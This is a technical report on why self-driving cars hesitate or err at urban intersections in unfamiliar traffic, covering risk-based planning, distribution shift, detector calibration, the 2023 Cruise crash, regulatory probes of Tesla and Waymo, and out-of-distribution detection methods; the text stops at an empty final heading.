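# Hesitation and Failure of Self-Driving Vehicles in Unfamiliar Traffic at Urban Intersections

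## How a driving system handles an intersection, and what counts as unfamiliar

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that, within stated limits, does the whole driving task without human supervision. Those limits, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system is designed for. Several companies now run self-driving vehicles as taxis. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, served 15 US cities in October 2026 and completed more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to 虎嗅网's *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够* (2026), a Chinese survey of the industry.

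Developers build these systems largely by training neural networks on recorded traffic. Some scenes at city intersections rarely appear in those recordings, such as traffic lights without power, a police officer directing cars by hand, or a crowd standing in the roadway. The vehicle may then misread the scene, stop and wait, or move when it should stay still. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that, even as the company grows, its cars keep running into new situations for which they have no set response.

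### An unprotected left turn

In an unprotected left turn, a vehicle turns across oncoming traffic with no green arrow to hold that traffic back. In the classical design described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), a chain of separate modules handles the turn.

Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off surfaces. Localization compares these data with a stored map to determine the vehicle's position. Perception turns the data into objects and their states, such as an oncoming van, a cyclist behind it, a pedestrian at the kerb and a green light. Prediction forecasts where the van, cyclist and pedestrian will be over the next several seconds. Planning chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and control converts that choice into steering, throttle and braking.

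The commitment to go falls in the planning stage. A simple planner uses a critical gap, the smallest space between two oncoming cars that it will accept. McGill, Rosman and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Risk Metrics for Navigating Occluded Intersections*, worked out a more careful version for junctions without lights, where buildings hide part of the traffic. Their planner cuts each lane into short segments. For every segment i it estimates the probability that a car is there, P(C_i), and the probability of an incident if one is, P(E_i | C_i). An incident can be a collision, a near miss or merely cutting someone off. The risk of entering at time t is the sum over all segments of all lanes:

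r_t = Σ P(E_i | C_i) × P(C_i | observations up to t)

A car too far away to arrive before the turn ends adds nothing to the sum. A car closer than its comfortable stopping distance counts in full, and between these limits the weight decreases exponentially with distance. The system cannot observe road segments behind a building, so it bases its estimate there on how busy the road usually is. At the most cautious setting, the planner treats every unseen segment as occupied.

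The vehicle enters when the estimated risk, r_t, drops below a threshold, r_go. Until then it slows and creeps forward, because this reveals more of the road and usually lowers the estimate. McGill and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on one-tenth-scale cars, where it did better than a planner that relied on gaps alone. Commercial systems are far larger and mostly learned, but the small model makes it easier to see why a car waits. Anything that keeps the estimated risk above r_go will prevent the car from entering, even when there is no danger.

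### Modular and end-to-end designs

A chain of modules is easy to debug because engineers can inspect what each one passes to the next and replace a weak part. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, its weakness is the hand-written rules that traditionally connected the modules. Driving situations are effectively unlimited, so nobody can write a rule for each.

An end-to-end network replaces the chain with a single learned mapping from sensor data to a path, or directly to steering and acceleration. Training adjusts every layer, back to the sensor input, to reduce the error in the final output. Developers commonly train the network first to imitate competent human drivers. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, to improve it on rare cases, many of them simulated. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who are optimistic about the approach, grant that the imitation phase struggles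 with rare scenes because examples are sparse or absent and the humans in them respond inconsistently.

Tesla is the best-known user of the single-network design. Its 2024 software replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with one network, and its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, says training signals now run "all the way from controls to sensor inputs", as Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports. The British company Wayve also trains one model for the whole task.

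Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two networks that work side by side. The faster one combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects. The slower one, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the vehicle's path, which a separate validation layer then checks. Waymo trains the main model end to end, but the model still produces explicit objects and a road layout that engineers can examine.

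The two camps are therefore closer than their marketing suggests. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" names a way of training, which a system made of modules can also use. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, which quotes him, also reports a "safety expert sub-system" inside Wayve's supposedly monolithic design. In China too, 虎嗅网 describes the technical ability provided by end-to-end networks, and by related networks that add language, as a requirement for large-scale operation but no longer the only advantage that can set a company apart. Perception, prediction and planning remain useful names for what a system must do, even where the software does not separate them. But where a network has no readable intermediate output, it is harder to tell afterwards which of the three failed.

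### What makes intersections hard

Vehicles' paths cross at intersections, so a misjudgment can cause a side-on collision. In 2016, 23% of fatal and 32% of non-fatal crashes in the United States happened at intersections, according to federal figures cited by McGill and colleagues. Buildings, parked vans and queueing traffic can hide other road users until there is little time to react.

Right of way also depends partly on negotiation. The rules specify who goes first, but in practice drivers creep forward, make eye contact, wave each other through and take turns. Waymo (2016) called these exchanges of nudge and response "silent conversations", and each move depends on how the other party reads the last one. Some people may also lawfully override the signals. A police officer can send traffic through a red light, and drivers must then obey the officer instead of the light.

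Crash records suggest that Waymo's vehicles handle ordinary intersection traffic well. Through June 2026, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. The comparison is the company's own and depends on how it adjusts the human benchmark, but plausible adjustments would not close the gap. It covers only crashes, so it leaves out failures such as a car standing for five minutes at a dark signal while traffic backs up behind it.

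### Training distribution and distribution shift

Let x be the sensor data and y the correct output, such as an object's label or, for a planner, the right action. The training data are samples from a joint distribution p_train(x, y), while the vehicle encounters samples from p_deploy(x, y) on the road. Distribution shift means that these distributions differ. A scene is out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, when the process that generated the training data would almost never have produced it.

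In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define a corner case as a sample whose probability under the training distribution is approximately zero. By this definition, fog stops being a corner case once the training set contains enough of it. They note that one earlier catalogue listed traffic jams as an anomaly, although some commercial systems operate only in traffic jams. Whether a scene is unfamiliar depends on the data a particular system was trained on, and whether the scene would surprise a person is a poor guide.

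A situation can be unfamiliar to a driving system and still fall inside its operational design domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) illustrate this with road signs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, though the model may never have learned that sign. A dark traffic signal on a mapped street in fine weather can easily be like the rare European sign, unfamiliar to the model but within the domain where the operator has promised that the vehicle can drive.

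Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which part of the distribution changes. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the correct answers for given inputs, p(y | x), stay the same, as when a model trained on daytime data drives at night. In a concept shift, p(y | x) changes and p(x) does not. For intersections, it is more practical to classify shifts by what is new in the scene.

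An intersection can be unfamiliar because something in it is new or looks different, such as a horse-drawn carriage waiting at the light or traffic signals washed out by low sun. These inputs are improbable under p_train(x), the distribution of the training data, and are mainly a problem for perception.

**Familiar objects in a new arrangement.** A traffic scene can be unfamiliar even when every object in it is familiar, as when two hundred people stand in the middle of a junction after a football match. The training data contain many pedestrians, but not in this quantity or place. Schmidt and colleagues note that known objects in odd places do not necessarily cause problems for a perception model that ignores location. The system may detect every person correctly but still have difficulty predicting the crowd's movements and planning around them, because it has almost no examples of what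 such a crowd does next.

An intersection can contain only familiar objects and still be unfamiliar because the rules have changed. The signals may have lost power, so that drivers must treat the junction as an all-way stop, or an officer may be waving cars through on red. This resembles a concept shift, in which the correct answer for the same input changes. But the officer is part of the input x, so the correct answer given the whole scene is the same as before, and only the answer given the colour of the light has changed. In ordinary traffic p_train(go | red) is close to zero for a car going straight on, and a network can do well in training by relying on that regularity alone. The regularity gives the wrong answer when an officer waves the car through.

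New arrangements and changed rules matter most at intersections, because a vehicle can perceive every item in the scene correctly there and still act wrongly. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) states that in practice recognizing a shift matters more than determining its type. That is reasonable for a vehicle that needs to notice trouble quickly, but the type matters to anyone repairing the fault, since a better object detector will not correct a planner that mishandles a dark traffic signal.

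Real scenes also mix types of unfamiliarity. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) breaks shift down into factors such as scene layout, time of day, season, weather and nearby road users, and measures driving performance according to which factors change and how many. Changes that occur together amplify each other. A power cut at night takes out both the traffic signals and the street lighting, and brings people out into the road.

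### Two opposite errors

In this report, hesitation means stopping, creeping or delaying where a competent driver would proceed, whatever the internal cause. The opposite error is proceeding when the vehicle should wait.

Lowering the planner's risk threshold, r_go, reduces unsafe entries but causes more needless waits, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both requires a better risk estimate, but that estimate is especially unreliable in an unfamiliar scene. It can be too high, as when harmless bystanders look like they are about to step into the road, or too low.

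A test therefore needs to catch both models that stop for anything unusual and models that ignore it. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark that Gerstenecker and colleagues built on the driving simulator CARLA, pairs 100 familiar routes with altered versions of the same routes. Some changes are irrelevant, and the model should drive on normally. Others require a new response, such as stopping for a fully blocked road, an example that *BLUE* (2026), a later paper on driving models, highlights.

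### How often a fleet meets a rare scene

Suppose some pattern at intersections turns up once per million miles. US drivers averaged 10,658 miles a year in the AAA Foundation's 2013–14 *American Driving Survey*, or about 600,000 miles over 56 years of driving. A driver would then meet the pattern 0.6 times on average. If encounters are independent, the chance of never meeting it is e^(−0.6), or about 55%. Waymo uses a longer driving life in its publicity, equating 270 million miles with more than 300 human lifetimes, or up to 900,000 miles each. Over 900,000 miles, the chance of never meeting the pattern is still about 41%.

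Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so it would have met a pattern that occurs once every million miles about 270 times. The operator therefore routinely encounters scenes that a person might see once in a lifetime. Vehicles on the same software also tend to respond in the same way, so a wrong response recurs until engineers correct it, whereas one person's mistake in such a scene usually doesn't carry over to other drivers.

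The 270 training examples are few compared with millions of ordinary turns, and they may not be much alike. If the pattern occurs in only one city, there would be even fewer examples, about 82 in the San Francisco Bay Area or nine in Atlanta, based on Waymo's mileage by area. Encounters are also not always independent. During a blackout, a large part of a city's fleet encounters dark signals in the same hour, as happened in San Francisco, and an average per million miles does not show this clustering.

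### Driverless services and driver assistance

The figures above cover only miles driven without a human driver. Most cars that steer themselves through intersections use driver assistance, in which the system steers and brakes but a human must supervise and remains responsible. This is Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation; a driverless taxi confined to its operational design domain is Level 4. The two can use closely related software. Tesla sells a driver-assistance product, FSD (Supervised), and in June 2025 began a robotaxi pilot in Austin on the same end-to-end architecture, at first with a safety driver in the passenger seat.

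Supervised and driverless vehicles provide different evidence about hesitation. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that the supervising driver's job includes taking over if the system hesitates. If the driver taps the accelerator after two seconds, nobody learns whether the car would have waited two more seconds or ten minutes. Such interventions show the developer when a human disagreed with the system, but they cut the hesitation short. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that driverless operation exposes situations that human supervisors "might unconsciously smooth over". Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, since its rival's mileage is mostly supervised, but the point holds for hesitation because only a vehicle with nobody at the wheel has to resolve a wait on its own.

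## How perception goes wrong in unfamiliar scenes

Perception errors can make a vehicle wait for a pedestrian who is not there or drive on because it has missed a real one. In ordinary traffic, the next camera frame or lidar scan corrects many of these errors within a fraction of a second. In an unfamiliar scene, the error tends to last because its cause stays in view.

### Objects outside the class list

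Developers train many object detectors on a fixed list of classes, such as car, truck, cyclist, pedestrian and traffic cone. Human labellers draw a box around every listed object in the training images or lidar scans, and the network learns to reproduce the boxes and their labels.

On the road, the detector converts sensor data into features, which are numerical descriptions of shape, texture and context. It then proposes boxes that might contain an object and gives each box a score for every class. Many designs add a "background" class for boxes with nothing of interest in them. The detector discards boxes with low scores and, where several boxes overlap heavily, keeps only the one with the highest score.

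A detector may completely miss a horse-drawn carriage waiting at the light if carriages aren't on its list of object classes. Labellers leave unlisted objects unmarked in the training images, and the network learns to treat everything unmarked as background. If a few carriages appeared in those images, the network learned to ignore carriages.

The detector may also merge the carriage with its surroundings, for example by grouping lidar points from the horse and a parked van into one large box. Or it may classify the driver as a pedestrian and discard the horse and carriage.

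The system may also draw an accurate box around a horse-drawn carriage but label it "truck". This does little harm while the carriage is standing still, because the car will avoid hitting a truck too. The label matters when the system predicts movement, because a prediction for a truck does not account for a horse shying at a car horn.

Developers can limit the effects of classification failures by adding a check that marks space as occupied whenever the sensors detect something solid there, whatever it is. The car can then brake for an object it cannot classify, although the check alone does not predict where the object will go.

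### Why a wrong label can come with high confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_1 to z_K into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A detector whose only classes are car, cyclist and pedestrian might produce logits of 5, 2 and 1 for the carriage. Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. The detector therefore labels the carriage a car with 93.6% confidence, against 4.7% for cyclist and 1.7% for pedestrian. Because it has no "none of these" option, the probabilities of the three classes must add up to 100%.

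Subtracting 10 from every logit gives −5, −8 and −9 but leaves the percentages unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The 93.6% measures how much better "car" fits than the other two classes, so the percentage can be high even when "car" fits poorly, as long as the others fit much worse.

An object unlike anything in the training data can receive a higher confidence score for "car" than an ordinary car does. Each logit is a weighted sum of features, so doubling the strength of every feature roughly doubles the logits. If the logits double from 5, 2 and 1 to 10, 4 and 2, the confidence in "car" rises from about 94% to 99.7%.

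A detector with a background class can still mislabel unfamiliar objects, because it learns that class mostly from road surfaces, buildings and trees. Some detectors avoid softmax and score each class separately, so all the scores can be low. But these detectors discard a box if all its scores fall below the threshold, so they miss the object instead of mislabeling it.

### Calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of all detections made with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort N detections into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin m with the share of its n_m detections that were correct:

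ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy(m) − confidence(m)|

Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections. For 800 of them, the average confidence is 95%, and 93% are correct. For the other 200, the average confidence is 70%, and 65% are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points.

The result applies only to the kind of traffic in the test data. In unfamiliar scenes, accuracy can fall while softmax confidence stays high. If a detector remains 95% confident but is right only 60% of the time, its calibration error in those scenes is 35 points. But if those scenes supply one detection in 1,000 and calibration is perfect elsewhere, the ECE over all traffic is only 0.035 points. A detector can therefore have a low overall ECE and still be very poorly calibrated in unfamiliar scenes, so developers need to measure those scenes separately.

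Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides all logits by a constant that engineers fit on held-out data. Dividing the carriage's logits by 2 lowers the confidence in "car" from 93.6% to 73.6%, but "car" remains the top class. A constant fitted on ordinary traffic also may not suit carriages.

ECE also leaves out objects that the detector misses. A missed pedestrian has no confidence score, so a detector can be well calibrated and still overlook people. Because confidence is such a poor guide to whether input is unfamiliar, developers also use separate scores to flag unfamiliar input.

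### Traffic signals and hidden pedestrians

A typical signal classifier chooses between red, yellow and green, perhaps with an extra class for "off" or "unknown". A dark signal gives the camera no light to detect, and at night its housing may be invisible too. Without a map, a car may treat the junction as one without signals and cross as if it had priority. With a map, the system can detect that an expected signal is not visible, but the same thing happens when a truck blocks the view or low sun dazzles the camera. The car should wait for a better view if a truck is in the way, but treat the junction as an all-way stop if the signal is dark.

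Software has to compare camera frames over time to recognize a flashing signal. US signals flash about once a second, so a camera that takes ten frames a second records roughly five lit frames followed by five dark ones. Any single frame of a flashing red light looks like either a steady red light or a signal that is off, but drivers should treat a flashing red light as a stop sign. LED signals can also pulse too fast for people to notice, so a camera with a short exposure may record some dark frames from a light that is working normally. Software that smooths out this flicker may also smooth out real flashing.

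At a large junction, a car may face half a dozen signals, including some for turning lanes and some for the next junction. The system can read every colour correctly and still apply the wrong signal to its own lane. The car may then wait at a green light because the turning lane has a red, or drive through a red because the neighbouring lane has a green.

A list of detected objects looks the same whether a stretch of pavement is empty or hidden behind a parked van, where there may be pedestrians. McGill and colleagues built a planner that avoids this confusion by giving unseen road segments a probability of being occupied, but it needs the perception system to report which areas are out of sight. Partly visible people may also score below the detection threshold, and someone lying on the ground looks unlike most pedestrians in training data.

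### How an error persists from frame to frame

A tracker links detections over time, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. For each new frame, it predicts where the tracked objects will be, matches those predictions with the new detections and updates the tracks. Most trackers require several detections before they start a track. They also keep an unmatched track for a short time, in case the object has only passed behind something.

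These rules work well against random errors. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is about one in ten trillion. Misses of an unfamiliar object are not independent, because whatever made the object hard to detect in the first frame is still there in the tenth. A phantom object or wrong label that recurs frame after frame can likewise turn into an established track.

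A tracker can also lose an object's identity when the object passes behind another. Suppose a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second disappears behind a cyclist riding the same way at 5 metres per second, and the tracker swaps their identities. If the system assumes constant speed, its three-second forecast places the pedestrian 10.8 metres too far along. If the tracker starts a new track instead, it has the right position but loses the pedestrian's history, including any sign that the person was about to stop or turn back.

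The prediction stage relies on these labels, velocities and histories, so it can produce a wrong forecast even when it works correctly. A track that remains in the middle of a junction after the person has left can keep the planner's risk estimate above its threshold for entering, so the car continues to wait. If the tracker deletes a track too early, the estimate falls while the person is still in the road.

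### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco and threw her into the lane of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise, which filed a redacted version of the findings with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the findings' separate timelines. The following table is based on that combined timeline, with times measured from the taxi's first contact with the pedestrian.

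| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | A lidar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies and tracks her correctly |
| −4.8 | The forecast paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian indicate a possible collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph; the taxi is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | Continuous tracking ends; classification and tracking become intermittent |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet before the point of contact |
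| −0.3 | The system classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | It commands braking and steering because the space ahead is occupied |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The first error was in prediction and planning. The system compared its own path with the forecast paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian, but it did not account for a possible collision between those two. Perception failed after the Nissan struck her. Training sets probably contain few pedestrians who look like a person tumbling over a car roof, but the published version leaves out most of the perception analysis, so the exact reason is not public. The taxi braked for an unknown object in occupied space only a quarter of a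 second before hitting her.

Whether the self-driving car could have avoided her is disputed. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted when the Nissan hit her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But the firm calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that deadline, which seems ample time for a computer to react. Koopman suggests the system could have responded when she landed in its lane, but if it had waited until then, it would have had to respond instantly.

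Cruise's collision detection system used the latest object tracks to work out which side of a car had been hit. After the car hit the pedestrian, she was so low and so close that its body largely blocked the lidars' view of her, leaving only a raised leg visible. Her recorded position was therefore wrong, and the system inferred an impact on the side of the car. It chose to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop and staying put, as it would have done for a frontal impact.

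The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the system did not recognise its position as a suitable stopping place and drove on, reaching 7.7 mph. A left-side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the system detected her legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The taxi stopped only because she was resisting its motion, which made one wheel turn differently from the others. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

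The dragging resulted from an error in position, and a better classifier would not have prevented it. The collision system treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, so Exponent ruled out the intermittent classification as a cause of the second movement. The investigators also found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, which means the components worked as designed in a situation the design did not cover.

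In that respect the case resembles the less dramatic failures at intersections, although here the vehicle moved when it should have stayed still. A person had just been struck a few feet away and had then disappeared from the car's tracking. Koopman argues that this alone should have required approval from remote staff before the car moved. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, the defect could arise after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

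### The investigation into Tesla at red lights

Outside investigators had access to the vehicle's internal data in the Cruise case, but the public evidence on Tesla's red-light violations consists mostly of complaints and crash reports. On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, into traffic violations by Teslas using the driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (FSD). The evaluation covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records 58 reports of violations, including running red lights and turning into oncoming lanes.

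Eighteen complaints and one media report were about red lights. In six further reports, a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an intersection against a red light and crashed into other vehicles. Four of these crashes caused injuries. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. These counts do not give a failure rate because they leave out how often cars with FSD engaged reached a red light.

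Complainants alleged, among other things, that the car failed to detect the traffic signal's state accurately or showed the wrong state on its screen. Repeated failures at one intersection could also come from an unusual signal layout or a map error, either of which might lead the system to use another lane's light.

Other evidence fits a planning error at least as well as a perception error. In some of the incidents, the car apparently came to a complete stop and then entered the intersection on red. A car that stops for a red light has probably detected it, so the failure came later. The car may have misread a change in the signals, followed a green light meant for another lane, or proceeded despite still detecting the red light. In an end-to-end system, the car's screen may not settle this, because the driving decision may not be based on the signal state it displays.

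NHTSA is mainly examining whether the car's unexpected actions leave the supervising driver enough warning and time to intervene. A finding that they do not would matter regardless of whether the original error was in perception or planning.

By December 3, 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline must cover how the system classified the signals, whether that classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with map data, what the system planned to do and what alerts the driver received. This information could help distinguish between the possible causes.

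In January 2026, Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) extended the deadline for most of Tesla's answers to February 23. Tesla expected to ask for more time on the individual incidents, which it could process at about ten a week. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* still listed the red-light inquiry as active in early 2026. The escalation in its headline concerned a different investigation.

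A crash report may reveal little about the cause. In July 2025, in a fatal crash outside the red-light count, a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed the driver of another car. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, found that Tesla's federal report listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged", with three fields redacted. This establishes that the system was on, but not whether the car detected the sign or whether the driver had time to brake.

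### What lidar, radar and maps add

Tesla's system relies mainly on cameras, whereas Waymo and Cruise combined cameras with lidar, radar and detailed maps. Lidar works in the dark, and its laser light reflects off a carriage even if the detector has no class for carriages. Radar measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, and works better in fog and heavy rain. Only the cameras can detect the colour of a traffic light. Maps can store the location of each signal and the lanes it controls, which helps the car handle unlit signals and choose the right light.

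A second sensor helps less if it tends to fail at the same moments as the first. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 2% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.04% of cases. If half of each sensor's misses happen because a van blocks the view of both, they miss the same person in about 1% of cases, or 25 times as often.

Blocked views are the most obvious error that cameras and lidar share, but they can share training errors too. If labellers use the same class list for camera images and lidar scans, both detectors learn to treat the same unlisted objects as background. In the Cruise collision, the sensors did complement each other, since a camera captured the legs of a person whom the lidars largely missed. But the software never turned the camera data into a tracked object. The map, which should have been an independent source, introduced another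 error.

Waymo's cars, which carry all three kinds of sensor, have also failed to recognize what lay ahead. In April 2026, several in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the defect to "failing to recognize the construction zone", to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both, so the public account does not separate perception from planning either. The new software improves both functions and slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so the car can respond before it is certain what the scene is.

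## Detecting that a scene is unfamiliar

A detector's confidence can be high even for kinds of objects absent from its training data, so developers add monitors that run alongside the driving system and estimate how unusual its input is. A monitor scores each object, image or scene and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The car can then slow down, leave more room or request human help.

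### How researchers grade a detector

A detector's detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs it flags. A more sensitive threshold raises both.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes this trade-off. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

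The false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is the share of ordinary scenes that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. It is closer to what an operator needs than AUROC, which also averages over thresholds that nobody would use on the road.

### Maximum softmax probability and energy

The simplest score takes a classifier's logits for one object and returns the probability of the top class:

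s(x) = max_k p_k

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a baseline method that flags an input as unfamiliar when the classifier's highest class probability is low. The method missed a horse-drawn carriage, which the classifier labelled a car with 93.6% confidence.

The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, takes the same logits but keeps their overall size, which softmax throws away:

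E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

A high energy score flags an input as unfamiliar. The carriage's logits of 5, 2 and 1 give an energy of −5.1. Subtracting 10 from each logit leaves the softmax percentages unchanged but raises the energy to 4.9, so energy can show that no class fits well. *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) gives the usual argument for energy, that it follows the probability density of the input and is less prone to overconfidence. But doubling the carriage's original logits lowers its energy to −10.0, which makes the carriage look more familiar.

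Both scores can therefore miss a new object that shares the features separating the known classes. When they score one object at a time, they also miss new arrangements of familiar objects and changes in the traffic rules. For example, if two hundred people are standing in a junction, the detector confidently labels each one a pedestrian, and it gives an officer directing traffic the same label.

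Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested such scores on 14 image classifiers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment will fix this, because the scores measure doubt about which known label to assign, and a classifier may have no such doubt about an unfamiliar object. Maximum softmax probability, the probability a classifier gives its top label, is still competitive with most newer scores on general image benchmarks.

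### Distance in feature space

A distance score takes the features from one of the network's last layers and measures how far they lie from those of the training data. The common version, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average μ_c:

D²(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the list of features and Σ describes how much they normally vary. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 2 in one feature adds 4 to the squared distance when that feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.04 when it is 10. A simpler variant measures the distance to the nearest training examples.

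The score depends on which features the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used the Mahalanobis distance to flag dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the training task had not required features that separate dogs from cats.

Unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data are the hardest to detect, and *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) calls them the most relevant to safety. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark, nearest-neighbour distance detected unfamiliar images far from the training classes better than maximum softmax did (AUROC of 90.2% against 85.2%), but it did worse on images similar to those classes (71.1% against 76.0%). *BootOOD* (2025) reports that many detection scores added to an already trained classifier plateau on similar images. Published figures can also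 overstate a detector's performance. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes tests that label a class "unfamiliar" although it was in the training data.

Applying a distance measure to single objects misses crowds and officers for the same reason softmax does. Features of the whole image might reveal a crowd, but an officer's raised hand occupies few pixels and may barely change those features.

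### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of networks that developers train separately on the same task. Each network receives the same input, and the score measures how much their answers differ. With H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, the calculation is:

disagreement = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose two networks each give an object a 50% chance of being a car and a 50% chance of being a cyclist. Their average prediction has an entropy of 0.69, and so does each network's prediction, so the disagreement score is zero. If one network is certain the object is a car and the other is certain it is a cyclist, the average prediction is the same, but each network's prediction has zero entropy, so the score is 0.69. The score is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and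 which more relevant data could reduce.

However, networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake. If every planner in an ensemble has learned that cars never go straight on at a red light, they will all produce the same plan to wait, even while an officer waves the car through. An ensemble can therefore miss a changed rule completely, and it can miss a new object or arrangement if all its members misread it in the same way.

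Li and colleagues add that disagreement among an ensemble's networks shrinks as ordinary training data grows, even on inputs unlike that data. The method may therefore become less effective as a fleet collects more data. On Shifts, a dataset of recorded vehicle movements, ensembles of five networks had AUROCs of 51% to 52%, no better than single networks. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) used those results as a baseline. Ensembles remain popular for estimating uncertainty, and some planners use the disagreement directly, but recent results give little reason to rely on it alone to detect unfamiliar scenes.

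### Reconstruction and likelihood

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. After training on ordinary scenes, it should rebuild unusual ones badly. The score is the squared difference between the input x and its reconstruction x̂:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

A likelihood score instead uses a generative model, which estimates how probable each input is under the training distribution, and returns −log p(x).

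An autoencoder's reconstruction error depends on how complex a scene is, not only on how unfamiliar it is. The autoencoder can rebuild an image of an empty junction with a dark traffic signal well because the image is simple, but it may rebuild a busy, ordinary junction poorly. The error can therefore stay low when a rule has changed or when the scene contains a small new object or a simple new arrangement. De Vita and colleagues found that reconstruction error had an AUROC of 50% on the Shifts dataset, the same as guessing.

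Likelihood alone also can't determine whether a scene is unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a scene x comes from an unfamiliar source depends on p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), and a model of ordinary traffic provides only the denominator. Li and colleagues found that generative models that fitted familiar images better did not consistently detect unfamiliar ones better. In one experiment, detection got steadily worse as the fit improved.

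### Tests with odd objects

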